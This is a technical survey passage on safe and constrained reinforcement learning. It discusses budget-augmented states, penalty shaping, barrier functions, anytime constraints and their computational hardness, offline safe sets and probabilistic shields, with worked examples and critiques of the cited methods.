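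Preventing violations from the first episode requires knowledge that neither schedule assumes. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy that is already safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded data. Their method, SOOPER, tracks the cost so far and makes a pessimistic estimate Q of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. In terms of the safety state, with the same discount for reward and cost, the agent may take its own action only if

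Q < z

Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. When the agent practises in its learned model of the task, the episode ends at that point, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. This again gives an unconstrained problem, but nobody has to choose a penalty size, because the penalty for running out of budget is the reward lost by switching to the cautious policy.

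Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy they use in training meets the constraint. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and costs, Gaussian noise and a well-calibrated model. The guarantee covers expected cost, so individual episodes may still exceed the budget. On a real remote-controlled race car, the method roughly doubled the reward of the initial policy and met the constraint throughout training in all five runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that every training episode in its simulated experiments was safe. It too starts from existing data, because a model trained from scratch is usually poorly calibrated at first.

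## Penalties that grow with the overspend, 2023 to 2026

The flat penalty n in the 2022 construction is the same whether an agent exceeds its budget by 1 or by 1,000. In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024) make the penalty depend on how much cost the agent has incurred. Their conference paper grew out of the 2023 manuscript *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, which contains the proofs. They also use finite penalties for a new purpose, to enforce constraints that permit some overspending. Sootla and colleagues had used a finite penalty to approximate an infinite one.

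### Charging for the whole cost of an episode

The state carries the accumulated cost, which gives the agent the same information as the remaining budget z. Costs are undiscounted, so a step with cost c changes the budget to z′ = z − c. Rewards have the usual discount γ. The designer chooses a positive number L, and the reshaped reward at step t is

- r, if z′ ≥ 0
- r − L·(d − z′)/γᵗ, if z ≥ 0 but z′ < 0
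- r − L·c/γᵗ, if z < 0

The middle case applies only once, at the step that breaks the budget. There, d − z′ is the total cost so far, including the current step, so this penalty covers all earlier costs too. Each later penalty covers only that step's cost. With a budget of 2 and a cost of 1 at each of four steps, the penalties are 0, 0, 3L and L.

The discount on the reward at step t cancels the division by γᵗ. If R is the discounted task reward of the episode and C its total cost, the reshaped total is therefore

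R if C ≤ d, and R − L·C if C > d

An agent that overspends keeps its task reward and still has a reason to limit further costs. But the penalty jumps from zero to more than L·d as soon as the total cost exceeds the budget d, rather than growing in proportion to the overspend. With a budget of 30, for example, a total cost of 30.1 incurs a penalty of 30.1L.

Dividing by γᵗ makes the reward depend on the step number as well as on s, z and a. Over 200 steps, the penalty for one unit of cost grows by a factor of about 7.5 if γ is 0.99 and about 28,500 if γ is 0.95. The problem is an ordinary MDP only if the state includes the step number. Fixed-length episodes also need the step number in the state, but in the pseudocode of Jiang and colleagues the neural networks receive only the original state and the accumulated cost.

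### What a large L guarantees

At L = 0 the reshaped problem has no constraint, and at L = ∞ it has the almost-sure constraint. Jiang and colleagues prove that a large enough finite L makes the solution satisfy a given expected-cost or chance constraint, but they do not prove that the solution is the best policy under that constraint.

The argument is short. Let V_free be the best expected reward without any constraint and V_safe the best under the almost-sure constraint. Let F be the average cost when only overspending episodes count and all others count as zero. The agent maximises E[R] − L·F. Some policy that never overspends scores V_safe, so the optimal policy scores at least as much, and its task reward is at most V_free. Therefore

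F ≤ (V_free − V_safe)/L

Each overspending episode costs more than d, so F is at least d times the probability of overspending. A chance constraint at level δ then holds whenever

L ≥ (V_free − V_safe)/(δ·d)

The expected cost also includes the episodes that stay within budget. If G is the most that such episodes can contribute to the average under any policy, the expected-cost constraint holds whenever

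L ≥ (V_free − V_safe)/(d − G)

These bounds are hard to use. Computing V_safe requires solving the almost-sure problem first. If some policy can spend exactly the budget in every episode, then G equals d, and no finite L satisfies the second bound.

The bounds also assume that at least one policy never overspends. Without such a policy, raising L can favour a policy that violates the expected-cost constraint over one that meets it. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has two policies. The first has a cost of 1 in 99 per cent of episodes and 2 in the rest, averaging 1.01. The second has a cost of 0 in 90 per cent of episodes and 2 in the rest, averaging 0.2. Only the second policy meets the constraint, but F is 0.02 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so a large L selects the first.

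Jiang and colleagues therefore claim too much in the abstract of the 2024 paper when they write that "increasing the penalty parameter always guarantees a feasible policy". They add that standard primal-dual methods, which include the Lagrangian method, lack this feature. In the three-step example, however, any Lagrange multiplier above 4 also satisfies the expected-cost constraint, though only by making the agent go slow throughout and earn 3. A large L penalizes only episodes that overspend, so the agent can use its budget and earns 6.5.

 

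### Penalties that make the solution optimal

Jiang and colleagues change the penalty to obtain policies that are the best under some constraint. One version penalizes only the excess over the budget. The penalty is L·(−z′)/γᵗ at the step where the agent exceeds the budget, and L·c/γᵗ at later steps, as before. Over the episode, these penalties add up to L·max(C − d, 0), which has no jump at the budget.

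Let β be the average excess of a policy that is optimal for this reward. No other policy with an average excess of at most β can have a higher task reward, because its reshaped total would then be higher too. The optimal policy is therefore the best one under an excess-loss constraint at level β. By the earlier argument, β is at most (V_free − V_safe)/L, so it shrinks to zero as L grows.

In another version, the penalty does not depend on the size of the cost. With steps counted from t = 0, the penalty is L·(t + 1)/γᵗ at the step that breaks the budget and L/γᵗ at every later step. Every overspending episode then loses L times the number of steps in the episode, regardless of how much it overspends. By the same reasoning, the solution is the best policy under a chance constraint that limits the probability of overspending to δ, where δ is the solution's own probability of overspending.

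In both versions L determines the level, which the designer learns only after solving the problem. Someone who wants β = 0.1 has to try different values of L and may find that none works. L is in effect a fixed Lagrange multiplier for the excess-loss or chance constraint. Chow and colleagues had already used end-of-episode penalties of both kinds, but they adjusted the multiplier during training to approach the required level.

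### The three-step example with graded penalties

In the three-step example, going fast earns a reward of 3 but has a one-half chance of incurring a safety cost of 1, while going slow earns 1 at no cost. The safety budget is 1. Backward induction gives the optimal policies for each form of penalty.

| What an overspending episode pays | L | Mean reward | Mean cost | Chance of overspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
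| L × whole cost | below 2 | 9 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| L × whole cost | 2 to 2.4 | 8 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| L × whole cost | above 2.4 | 6.5 | 0.875 | 0 |
| L × excess over the budget | below 4 | 9 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| L × excess over the budget | above 4 | 6.5 | 0.875 | 0 |
| L × number of steps | below 4/3 | 9 | 1.5 | 1/2 |
| L × number of steps | 4/3 to 2 | 8 | 1.25 | 1/4 |
| L × number of steps | above 2 | 6.5 | 0.875 | 0 |

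Always going fast earns a mean reward of 9. The almost-sure policy, which goes fast until the first cost and slow afterwards, earns 6.5. In seven out of eight episodes it incurs a total cost of exactly 1, so G is 7/8. The bound for the expected-cost constraint is therefore (9 − 6.5)/(1/8) = 20, although any L above 2.4 is enough.

The figure of 2.4 comes from the second step, when the agent has two steps left and has already used its budget. Going slow twice earns 2. Going fast earns 3 but has a one-half chance of an immediate charge of 2L. If the charge comes, the agent does best to go fast again at the last step, for a value of 3 − L/2. If it does not, the agent goes slow and earns 1. The average is

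3 − L + (3 − L/2)/2 + 1/2 = 5 − 1.25L

which falls below 2 when L exceeds 2.4.

When the penalty applies only to the excess, each fast step after the budget has run out is worth 3 − L/2, and a slow step is worth 1. The agent therefore switches from fast to slow at L = 4 in all these cases, and the average excess is 5/8 for any smaller L and 0 for any larger one. A designer cannot get an average excess of 1/4 by choosing L.

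The agent can reach the expected-cost optimum of 7 only at exactly L = 4, where all choices are tied once the budget has run out. It has to break these ties in a particular way. It could go fast at every step in one episode out of five and follow the almost-sure policy in the others. It could also follow a deterministic rule, going fast again after the first cost only if that cost came at the second step. But the reshaped reward does not favour either method over the other optimal policies, whose task rewards range from 6.5 to 9.

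The policy worth 8 always goes fast at the first two steps. At the third, it goes fast if it has incurred no cost or has already overspent, and slow otherwise. This is the best policy under a chance constraint of 1/4, one point better than going fast twice and slow once. Under a chance constraint of 0.1, the best option is to use this policy in 40 per cent of episodes and the almost-sure policy in the rest, for an average of 7.1, but no value of L makes that mixture the only optimal choice.

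Rare violations still require a large L. If going fast incurs a cost with probability e, the penalty on the excess deters speeding only when L is above 2/e, which is 200 for e = 1/100. The flat penalty has a similar threshold of 2/e − 3.

### Grid worlds and highways

Jiang and colleagues added the whole-cost penalty to two learning algorithms. Safe DQN learns a value for each of a finite set of actions. Safe SAC, based on soft actor-critic, also excludes actions whose predicted cost would exceed the budget, so its results do not isolate the effect of the penalty.

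Both algorithms change L during training. In the grid-world and highway tests of Safe SAC, L started at 2 and fell by 5 per cent after each batch in which every episode stayed within budget, to a minimum of 0.1. L never rises under this rule, so training cannot correct a starting value that is too low. The rule also depends on the worst episode in the batch, although most of the tests used a constraint on expected cost. *CCPO* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) also combines a safety state with adaptive penalty factors, but it targets the almost-sure constraint.

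An agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid world with 18 pits. It earns 100 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at every step. Each pit it enters adds between 1 and 1.5 to the cost, and the average cost must not exceed 2. A random move replaces the agent's choice 5 per cent of the time. The shortest route has a high cost, and the safe route is much longer.

Safe DQN and Safe SAC earned similar rewards and met the constraint after about 1,000 episodes. The two rival methods, which estimate costs to turn the budget into a limit on each decision, did not meet the constraint. One of them earned more than Safe DQN and Safe SAC but violated the constraint by a wide margin.

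The theory does not explain this success. Random moves can take the agent along any route, including one through several pits, so every policy has some chance of overspending. V_safe therefore does not exist in this grid world, and the bounds on L do not apply.

In the highway task, the agent drives on a four-lane road among 50 cars that move at random. It earns rewards for speed and for using the right-hand lane, but the constraint limits how long it can drive fast in that lane. Safe SAC earned a high reward within the limit, while Safe DQN learned slowly. Safe DQN also failed to complete a related merging task, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the size of the augmented state space. In another task, where the agent has to get past a puddle, Safe DQN kept within its budget but never reached the goal.

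Jiang and colleagues also tested fixed values of L with Safe SAC. In the grid world, 1, 5 and 10 all worked, and 0.001 was little better than no penalty. On the highway, 1 worked well and larger values made the agent overcautious. When they removed the penalty but kept the accumulated cost and the restriction on actions, the agent performed poorly in the grid world and was overcautious on the highway. They acknowledge that the starting value and floor of L may need tuning for each task.

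The evidence for the other constraints is weaker. In the test of the excess-loss constraint, Safe SAC did about as well as a rival algorithm designed to limit CVaR. But the rival was set to be nearly risk-neutral, and the comparison reports average reward and cost, which are poor measures of the excess. Jiang and colleagues did not test chance constraints because, they said, no rival method existed, although Chow and colleagues had proposed one in 2015. They also did not compare their penalties with the flat penalty, so the tests do not show whether scaling the penalty with the cost works better in practice.

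### A penalty the agent can earn back

When a constraint limits a long-run average, the agent can make up for past violations, so the penalty should be recoverable. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, by Yu, Bae and Lee, provides such a penalty for tasks that never restart.

Let g be the cost allowed per step minus the cost the agent actually incurs. The long-run average of g must be at least zero. The safety state starts at z = 0 and follows z′ = z + g, so it rises when the agent costs less than the allowance and falls when it costs more. Write x = −z for the running violation, which is negative when the agent has a surplus. The reshaped reward is

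r̃ = r + Φ(x) − Φ(x′)

where Φ, the Huber potential, has three parts:

- Φ(x) = 0, if x ≤ 0
- Φ(x) = Λx²/(2W), if 0 < x ≤ W
- Φ(x) = Λ(x − W/2), if x > W

The slope of Φ is the penalty per unit of further violation. It is zero while the agent has a surplus, rises in proportion to the violation, and stays at Λ once the violation reaches W. With Λ = 2 and W = 10, going from a violation of 4 to 5 adds a penalty of 0.9, and going from 14 to 15 adds 2. If the agent brings the violation back from 5 to 4, it recovers the 0.9.

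Because each step adds one value of Φ and subtracts the next, all the intermediate values cancel. The sum over T steps is

total reshaped reward = total task reward − Φ(final violation)

Without discounting, the penalty on an episode's excess has the same structure. As W shrinks to zero, Φ(x) becomes Λ·max(x, 0), which equals that penalty with L = Λ.

Within the curved part, the penalty per additional unit of violation is proportional to the violation accumulated so far. The multipliers of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues behave similarly, but their policy is chosen as if the current multiplier would never change. Here the violation is part of the state, so the agent can plan for how its actions will change the penalty rate.

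In a continuing version of the three-step example, the agent may incur an average cost of 1/3 per step, and a fast step always costs 1/2. The rewards are divided by 3, so fast earns 1 and slow earns 1/3. The best long-run plan goes fast two thirds of the time. A fast step gains 2/3 in reward for 1/2 in cost, so it stops being worthwhile when the penalty per unit of cost passes 4/3. With the settings that Yu, Bae and Lee recommend, Λ is 6 here and W is 100 for a run of 10,000 steps, and the penalty reaches 4/3 at a violation of about 22. An agent that knows the task therefore lets its violation climb to about 22, then mixes fast and slow steps to keep it there. Its average cost over the whole run exceeds the allowance by only about 0.002 per step. This mixture arises because the penalty changes with the state, and a fixed L could not produce it.

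### Learning at the optimal rate

Yu, Bae and Lee prove how fast an agent using this reward can learn an unfamiliar task. They measure its regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best policy that meets the constraint, and its total constraint violation. With high probability, both are at most of order √T after T steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve on that rate for both at once.

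The algorithm divides the run into √T blocks of √T steps. Before each block, it estimates the transition probabilities from past experience and plans on the augmented state, with a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried. It also limits how much the estimated values can differ between original states that share the same z. The agent then follows the plan and carries z over to the next block. Because the rule for updating z is known, the agent has to learn only the original transitions, and it can pool its experience of each state and action across all values of z.

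The proof first bounds the regret in the augmented problem. Through the cancelling sum, this becomes a bound of order √T on

regret + Φ(final violation)

Since Φ is never negative, the regret is within the same bound. The violation is harder to bound because regret can be negative, as an agent that overspends may earn more reward than the constrained optimum. But strong duality limits this gain to about λ* per unit of violation, where λ* is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. If Λ is larger than λ*, a large violation raises Φ by more than it can lower the regret, so the violation must also be of order √T.

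Choosing Λ requires knowing the Slater constant κ, a margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint in the long run. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ* is at most 1/κ, so Yu, Bae and Lee set Λ to 2/κ. In the continuing example, always going slow leaves a margin of 1/3, so Λ is 6.

The shape of Φ affects the rate. Its straight part limits the charge for any single step. Its curved part helps because even the best policy meets the constraint only on average, and its violation may drift by about √H over a block of H steps. The curve keeps the average charge for this drift to about ΛH/W, which stays constant when W = H. If Φ had a sharp corner at zero instead, the charge could be of order √H per block, and the same argument would give a bound of order T^(3/4).

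The result requires the task to be weakly communicating, meaning that the agent can travel between any two states in one group and eventually leaves all other states for good under any policy. There must be finitely many states and actions, and the reward and the constraint signal must be known and deterministic. Yu, Bae and Lee also assume that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and has the same long-run averages from every starting state. The algorithm needs two numbers that describe how much the starting state matters under that policy, and a learner would not normally know them.

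For weakly communicating tasks, Chen, Jain and Luo proved bounds of order T^(2/3) in 2022. They also gave an algorithm with √T bounds, but nobody knows how to solve its planning problem efficiently. In 2023, Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff gave an efficient method for larger, linearly structured tasks, with bounds of order T^(3/4). Yu, Baek and Lee improved these bounds to T^(2/3) earlier in 2026. Ignoring constants, reducing the average violation tenfold takes 100 times as many steps at the √T rate, 1,000 times as many at T^(2/3) and 10,000 times as many at T^(3/4).

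The method of Yu, Baek and Lee has an error of order T^(2/3) because of its Lagrange multiplier. The method updates the multiplier once per block of H steps, using a total violation that can be as large as H. Even with the best step size, this adds an error of order √(HT). Shorter blocks reduce this error but increase the error from planning in blocks, which is of order T/H. The two balance at H = T^(1/3), where both are of order T^(2/3). A fixed reward on the augmented state avoids the multiplier error, so the blocks can be longer.

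In a simulated task with eight states and two actions, the new algorithm had lower regret and violation over 32,000 steps than the multiplier method. With two older methods, the violation grew in proportion to time. However, Yu, Bae and Lee used smaller values than the theorem specifies for some settings, and calculated the Slater constant and the other inputs from the true model. They have not extended the √T rate to linearly structured tasks, where tracking z makes the value function harder to estimate and their analysis gives T^(2/3) again.

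### Recording the first violation

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that the agent is ever in an unsafe state. The two binary coordinates that *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, by Cordiano, He and De Schutter, adds to the state for this purpose are ξ, which is 1 while the path has been safe, and ψ, which marks the first violation:

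ξ′ = ξ if the next state is safe, and 0 otherwise

ψ′ = ξ − ξ′

The constraint requires the expected sum of ψ to be at most δ. The state also includes the discount weight φ, which starts at 1 and follows φ′ = γφ. Including φ allows the reward to be discounted while the constraint is not. It also keeps the reward a function of the state, whereas dividing by γᵗ would make the reward depend on the time step as well.

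For a fixed multiplier λ, the agent maximises the sum of φ·r − λψ, an ordinary problem on the augmented state. The method adjusts λ during training, as the Lagrangian method does, so the designer can choose the constraint level in advance. The agent incurs the penalty λ only once, at the first violation, however serious that violation is. Further violations add no penalty, so the agent's best policy after the first is to ignore safety altogether.

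Cordiano, He and De Schutter state that the method converges to a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. Their proof assumes that the probability of a violation converges when the multiplier λ does, which need not happen. In the three-step example, with overspending as the violation and δ = 0.1, λ approaches 6. The best policy overspends in a quarter of episodes when λ is just below 6 and never overspends when λ is just above it. The agent must randomise to achieve the optimum of 7.1.

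Cordiano, He and De Schutter tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target with at most a 10 per cent chance of hitting an obstacle. From one starting point, the vehicle hit the obstacle in 4.5 per cent of 200 runs, and after a hit it took the shortest route, straight through the obstacle. A controller that planned several steps ahead using random samples of the noise hit it in 17 per cent of runs and had a higher average task cost. The new method took about 0.01 seconds to choose an action, and the other controller took 2.94 seconds. With the new method, the vehicle stayed within the 10 per cent limit from 168 of 185 starting points. From six of the others, it hit the obstacle in more than 20 per cent of runs, and the worst rate was 71 per cent. They suggest that errors in the learned value function or too little training data may be responsible.

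## Ruling out unaffordable actions, and the cost of a larger state space

A penalty leaves the agent free to exceed the safety budget and deters it only if the penalty is large enough. Several methods instead compute which actions the remaining budget z can cover in every possible future, and forbid the rest. In the three-step example, the agent may go fast while z is 1 but must go slow once z is 0. Under that rule, an agent that maximises only its task reward earns the almost-sure optimum of 6.5, without anyone having to choose a penalty size. The rule would be the same if going fast used up budget only once in 1,000 tries, whereas a flat penalty would have to exceed 1,997.

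### The smallest budget an action needs

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which each step either causes damage or does not, so the safety cost of a step is 1 or 0. The budget d is the maximum number of damaging steps allowed in an episode.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* first replaces the budget with a ban on incurring damage once the budget is used up. On the augmented state (s, z), it defines a new damage signal that is 1 only if the agent incurs damage when z is already 0. Staying within the original budget then means never triggering this signal. The proof matches the histories of the two problems one to one, which is possible because past damage determines every value of z and each drop in z marks a damaging step. Every policy for one problem therefore corresponds to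 a policy for the other with the same expected reward and the same chance of failure. Since the new signal must never be 1, its expected total must be zero. This is an expected-cost constraint, so the usual theory gives an optimal policy that depends only on s and z.

A two-action task shows what z adds. Going left earns a reward of 1 and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a budget of 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. A policy that ignores z can guarantee staying within the budget only by always going right. If the constraint only limits expected damage to 5, a policy that ignores z can go left with probability 5/6 at every step. It also earns 5 on average, but it causes more than five units of damage in about a third of episodes.

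To decide which actions to forbid, let k(s, a) be the smallest budget that is sure to cover action a in state s if the agent is as careful as possible afterwards. It satisfies

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ]

where damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if that transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take the action only if k(s, a) ≤ z. The formula takes the maximum over next states because the agent must be ready for the worst outcome, and the minimum over next actions because it can choose those. For example, if a robot can enter a corridor unharmed but has to scrape a wall to get out, entering needs a budget of 1. The calculation starts from k = 0 everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly. The starting point matters because adding a constant to any solution gives another solution.

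Each state-action pair has only one value of k, however large the budget, so the safety calculation does not grow with d, though the search for the best reward still needs z in the state. The formula depends only on which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, so an estimated model is good enough if it includes every possible outcome, even if its probabilities are wrong.

Rare outcomes still take many samples to discover. Suppose there are S states and A actions, and no possible outcome has a probability below μ. Then *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* shows that, to find them all with probability at least 1 − η, it is enough to try each action in each state

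(1/μ) · log(2S²A/η)

times. With 100 states, four actions and 95 per cent confidence, that is 143 tries if μ is 1/10 and about 14,300 if μ is 1/1,000. The penalty method needed a larger n for rare violations, and this one needs more data.

### Learning the ban from experience

An agent can also learn the ban as it goes. Castellano and colleagues use a barrier function B(s, a), which is 0 if the agent can still avoid all damage after taking the action and −∞ if it cannot. The agent assumes at first that every action is safe. After each step with observed damage D, it updates

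B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′)

The logarithm is 0 if no damage occurs and −∞ if it does, so a single damaging outcome permanently bans an action. A single arrival in a state where every action is already banned has the same effect. A safe action can't lead to either outcome, so the agent never bans a safe action by mistake. The agent learns the ordinary value of each action separately and adds B to it. For a budget above zero, it follows the same procedure on the augmented state.

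The expected number of samples before the agent has found every unsafe action is at most

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · log(SA + 1)

where ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability and L is the longest delay before an unsafe action can reveal itself through damage. This bound also limits how many unsafe actions the agent takes along the way. It assumes that the agent can try any action in any state on demand, which a simulator allows but a physical robot usually does not. Castellano and colleagues accept that, without a model, violations during training are unavoidable.

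Learning how likely an action is to cause damage takes far more data than learning that it can. If an action causes damage one time in ten, the first damage occurs after ten tries on average. Suppose a designer tolerates a small risk and wants to separate actions with a risk above 10 per cent from those with a risk of at most 5 per cent. With a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting an acceptable action, the bound Castellano and colleagues give for their test is about 146 tries for each unsafe action.

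One experiment tested the barrier on a simulated robot that moves at constant speed around an obstacle in a walled square, with no damage allowed. After learning the barrier, the robot learned to reach a goal and succeeded in all 100 test runs, while a standard agent succeeded in 49 of 100, even after 50,000 episodes. But this comparison leaves out the two million episodes spent learning the barrier. The robot with the barrier also kept further from the obstacle than necessary, probably because the method divided the square into a coarse grid and banned an action throughout a cell if it was unsafe anywhere in that cell.

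Banning risky actions leaves none to choose from when every action carries some risk, as can happen with Gaussian noise. The barrier is then −∞ everywhere, whereas a finite penalty would still produce a policy.

### A limit at every step

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) allows costs of any size, including negative ones, but requires the running total to stay within the budget after every step, with probability one. For a car, burning fuel is a cost, refuelling is a negative cost, and the budget is a full tank. The car can't run on fuel it will buy later, so the limit has to hold throughout the trip. If costs are never negative, this requirement is the same as the almost-sure constraint.

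They build a list of augmented states forward from the start of the episode. From each pair (s, z) on the list, they consider only actions whose largest possible cost is at most z, and add every pair those actions can lead to. The list therefore leaves out most of the pairs a careful agent would never reach. Since they check costs only one step ahead, the agent may still reach a dead end, where every action might exceed the budget. Backward induction gives dead ends a value of −∞, so the final policy avoids them. There are no dead ends if a zero-cost action is always available.

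Solving this augmented MDP gives an optimal policy for the original problem, and that policy can be deterministic. If a randomised policy is safe, every action it might take is also safe, so always choosing the best of those actions works at least as well.

The optimal value can change abruptly with the budget. In the three-step example, lowering the budget from 1 to 0.99 rules out going fast altogether, and the value falls from 6.5 to 3. McMahan and Zhu say this is why linear programming, which works for expected-cost constraints, fails here.

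They prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose there is only one state, and at step i the agent either takes item i or skips it. The reward for taking it is the item's value, the safety cost is its weight and the budget is the weight limit. A policy that always stays within the budget then selects a set of items that fits, so a fast method for the constrained problem would also solve the knapsack problem quickly. The problem is hard even though nothing in the task is random. Under an expected-cost constraint, the agent could take an item half the time and count half its weight, which makes the problem easy.

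With two budgets, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. Suppose the agent must assign each item's weight to one of two budgets, each equal to half the total weight. It can stay within both budgets only if the items split into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether they do is a well-known NP-hard problem. So unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a poor solution in every case.

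### How quickly the states multiply

The difficulty comes from the number of different total costs the agent may have to remember. Suppose it can choose whether to incur a cost of 1 at the first step, 2 at the second, 4 at the third, and so on. Each combination of choices gives a different total, so every step doubles the number of possible totals. If the cost is instead 0 or 1 at every step, many combinations give the same total, and the number of possible totals grows by only one per step.

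| Steps taken | Totals with costs 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Totals with a cost of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 31 |

The augmented MDP may need a copy of each original state for every possible total cost within the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that exact planning takes polynomial time if the number of digits in the costs grows no faster than the logarithm of the problem size. For example, costs in steps of 0.1 are manageable, but costs with 20 digits may not be.

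Rounding the costs reduces the number of possible totals. With the doubling costs over 20 steps and a budget of 500,000, every whole number up to the budget is a possible total, which makes 500,001 copies of the state. If the agent rounds each cost down to a multiple of 2,500 before recording it, only 201 totals remain. Rounding omits less than 2,500 per step, so while the recorded total is within the budget, the true total is below 550,000, or 10 per cent over the budget.

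Because the record understates the cost, every policy that meets the true budget is still allowed, and the best policy on the rounded problem earns at least the true optimum. McMahan and Zhu use this principle to find, in polynomial time, policies that earn the optimal value and exceed the budget by at most a chosen amount or percentage. They assume the largest possible cost is not too large compared with either the size of the problem or the budget, since otherwise the range of totals could still need too many grid points. Their method also works for continuous costs. A strict version allows no overspending, but its guarantee on reward is weaker. In the three-step example, rounding the cost of 1 up even slightly would again reduce the value from 6.5 to 3.

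*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives up a little reward instead. Its method tracks in the state how much reward the agent still has to earn, and finds policies that meet the constraint and are nearly the best among deterministic ones. It covers anytime, almost-sure and expected-cost constraints. The choice is the same in the knapsack problem, where rounding the weights down can overfill the bag, but rounding the values only risks packing a slightly less valuable set.

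Even when the totals are rounded, the larger state space can require a lot of computation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* rounds the safety state to a grid with spacing 1/√T for a run of T steps. This changes the total by at most √T/2 over the whole run, which is no more than the violation the method already allows. But the grid has about 4T^(3/2) points, or four million for a run of 10,000 steps, and each original state needs a copy at every point. Computing time grows like T^(5/2), so a run ten times as long takes about 316 times as many operations.

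A neural network that takes z as an input avoids listing these states, but it still has to learn how to act at each budget level.

### Safe sets from recorded data

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to previously collected data, with no further trials. It first ignores the reward and estimates Q_C(s, a), the lowest expected discounted cost the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. V_C(s) is the lowest value of Q_C over the available actions. A state is safe at budget z if V_C(s) ≤ z, and an action is allowed if Q_C(s, a) ≤ z, so one estimate of Q_C gives the safe set for every budget.

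In a deterministic task, the agent can track its remaining budget with the usual update, z′ = (z − c)/γ. A deterministic policy then meets the constraint if and only if it takes only allowed actions.

Randomness breaks this rule. Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads with equal probability to a state that needs no budget or to one that needs at least 2. Its expected cost is 1, so an agent with a budget of 1 may take it. In the bad case, the agent arrives with a budget of 1 in a state that needs 2, and no action is allowed. *Beyond Hard Constraints* therefore uses a different update:

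z′ = V_C(s′) + (z − Q_C(s, a))/γ

The agent receives the minimum that the next state needs, plus whatever it had to spare. In the example, it continues with 0 in the good case and 2 in the bad one. The agent always has an allowed action, and the average cost stays within the original budget, although a single episode can exceed it. Here z is an allowance for expected future cost, as in the budgeted MDPs of Carrara and colleagues, but a fixed formula, rather than the policy, sets it.

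The fixed formula can be too strict. In the three-step example, V_C is always 0, so each fast step lowers z by one half. With a budget of 0.75, one fast step leaves 0.25, which is too little for another, so the agent earns 5. The true optimal policy takes a second fast step half the time and earns 6 on average.

To learn the rewards, the method takes each recorded transition, draws a random budget between Q_C(s, a) and the largest possible value, calculates the next budget z′, and adds both budgets to the record. Every transition can be used, and the original data need not include budgets. A standard offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on these records. Such algorithms stay close to the actions in their data, so training needs no explicit ban or penalty on actions that would exceed the budget.

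The method kept the average cost within budget on all 38 tasks of a standard benchmark and earned the highest reward of any safe method on 16 of them. The four other methods in the comparison can also adapt to different budgets. In the table, rewards are normalised and a cost of 1 equals the whole budget.

| Group of tasks | Mean reward | Mean cost | Best mean reward of a rival within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
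| Safety Gym (21) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

Only the driving tasks show a large gain in reward. The averages also hide violations. On one button-pressing task, the average cost was 0.79 with a spread of 2.10, so some runs must have gone well over the budget.

A second test used about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent had to follow the routes of experienced captains while avoiding other vessels, with a cost of 1 for coming within 555 metres of one. Its rate of close encounters was 26 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the captains, and it reached its destination in 88 per cent of runs. The three other methods had fewer close encounters, between 11 and 23 per cent, but reached the destination in at most 73 per cent of runs. The other ships followed their recorded paths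 and could not react, which may have made some encounters harder to avoid than at sea.

### Shields that allow a set amount of risk

A shield restricts an agent's actions during and after training. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build one for a chance constraint, which requires the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to be at most p. They add a risk allowance q to the state. This allowance starts at p and limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current state.

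The shield also needs β(s), the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from s. At each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, together with a new allowance for each state that may follow. The choice must meet two conditions:

- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- The new allowance for each next state s′ is at least β(s′).

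If q is 0.05 and an action leads with equal probability to states with β of 0 and 0.08, the agent may take it, because the average β is 0.04, which is less than q. If the second state had a β of 0.12, the average would be 0.06, and the agent could take the action only by mixing it with a safer one.

Any policy that depends only on s and q and obeys these conditions keeps the overall risk within p. This includes an untrained policy, so the limit holds from the first episode of training. But the limit applies to each episode separately, so with p = 0.01, a training run of 1,000 episodes could still include about ten that reach an unsafe state.

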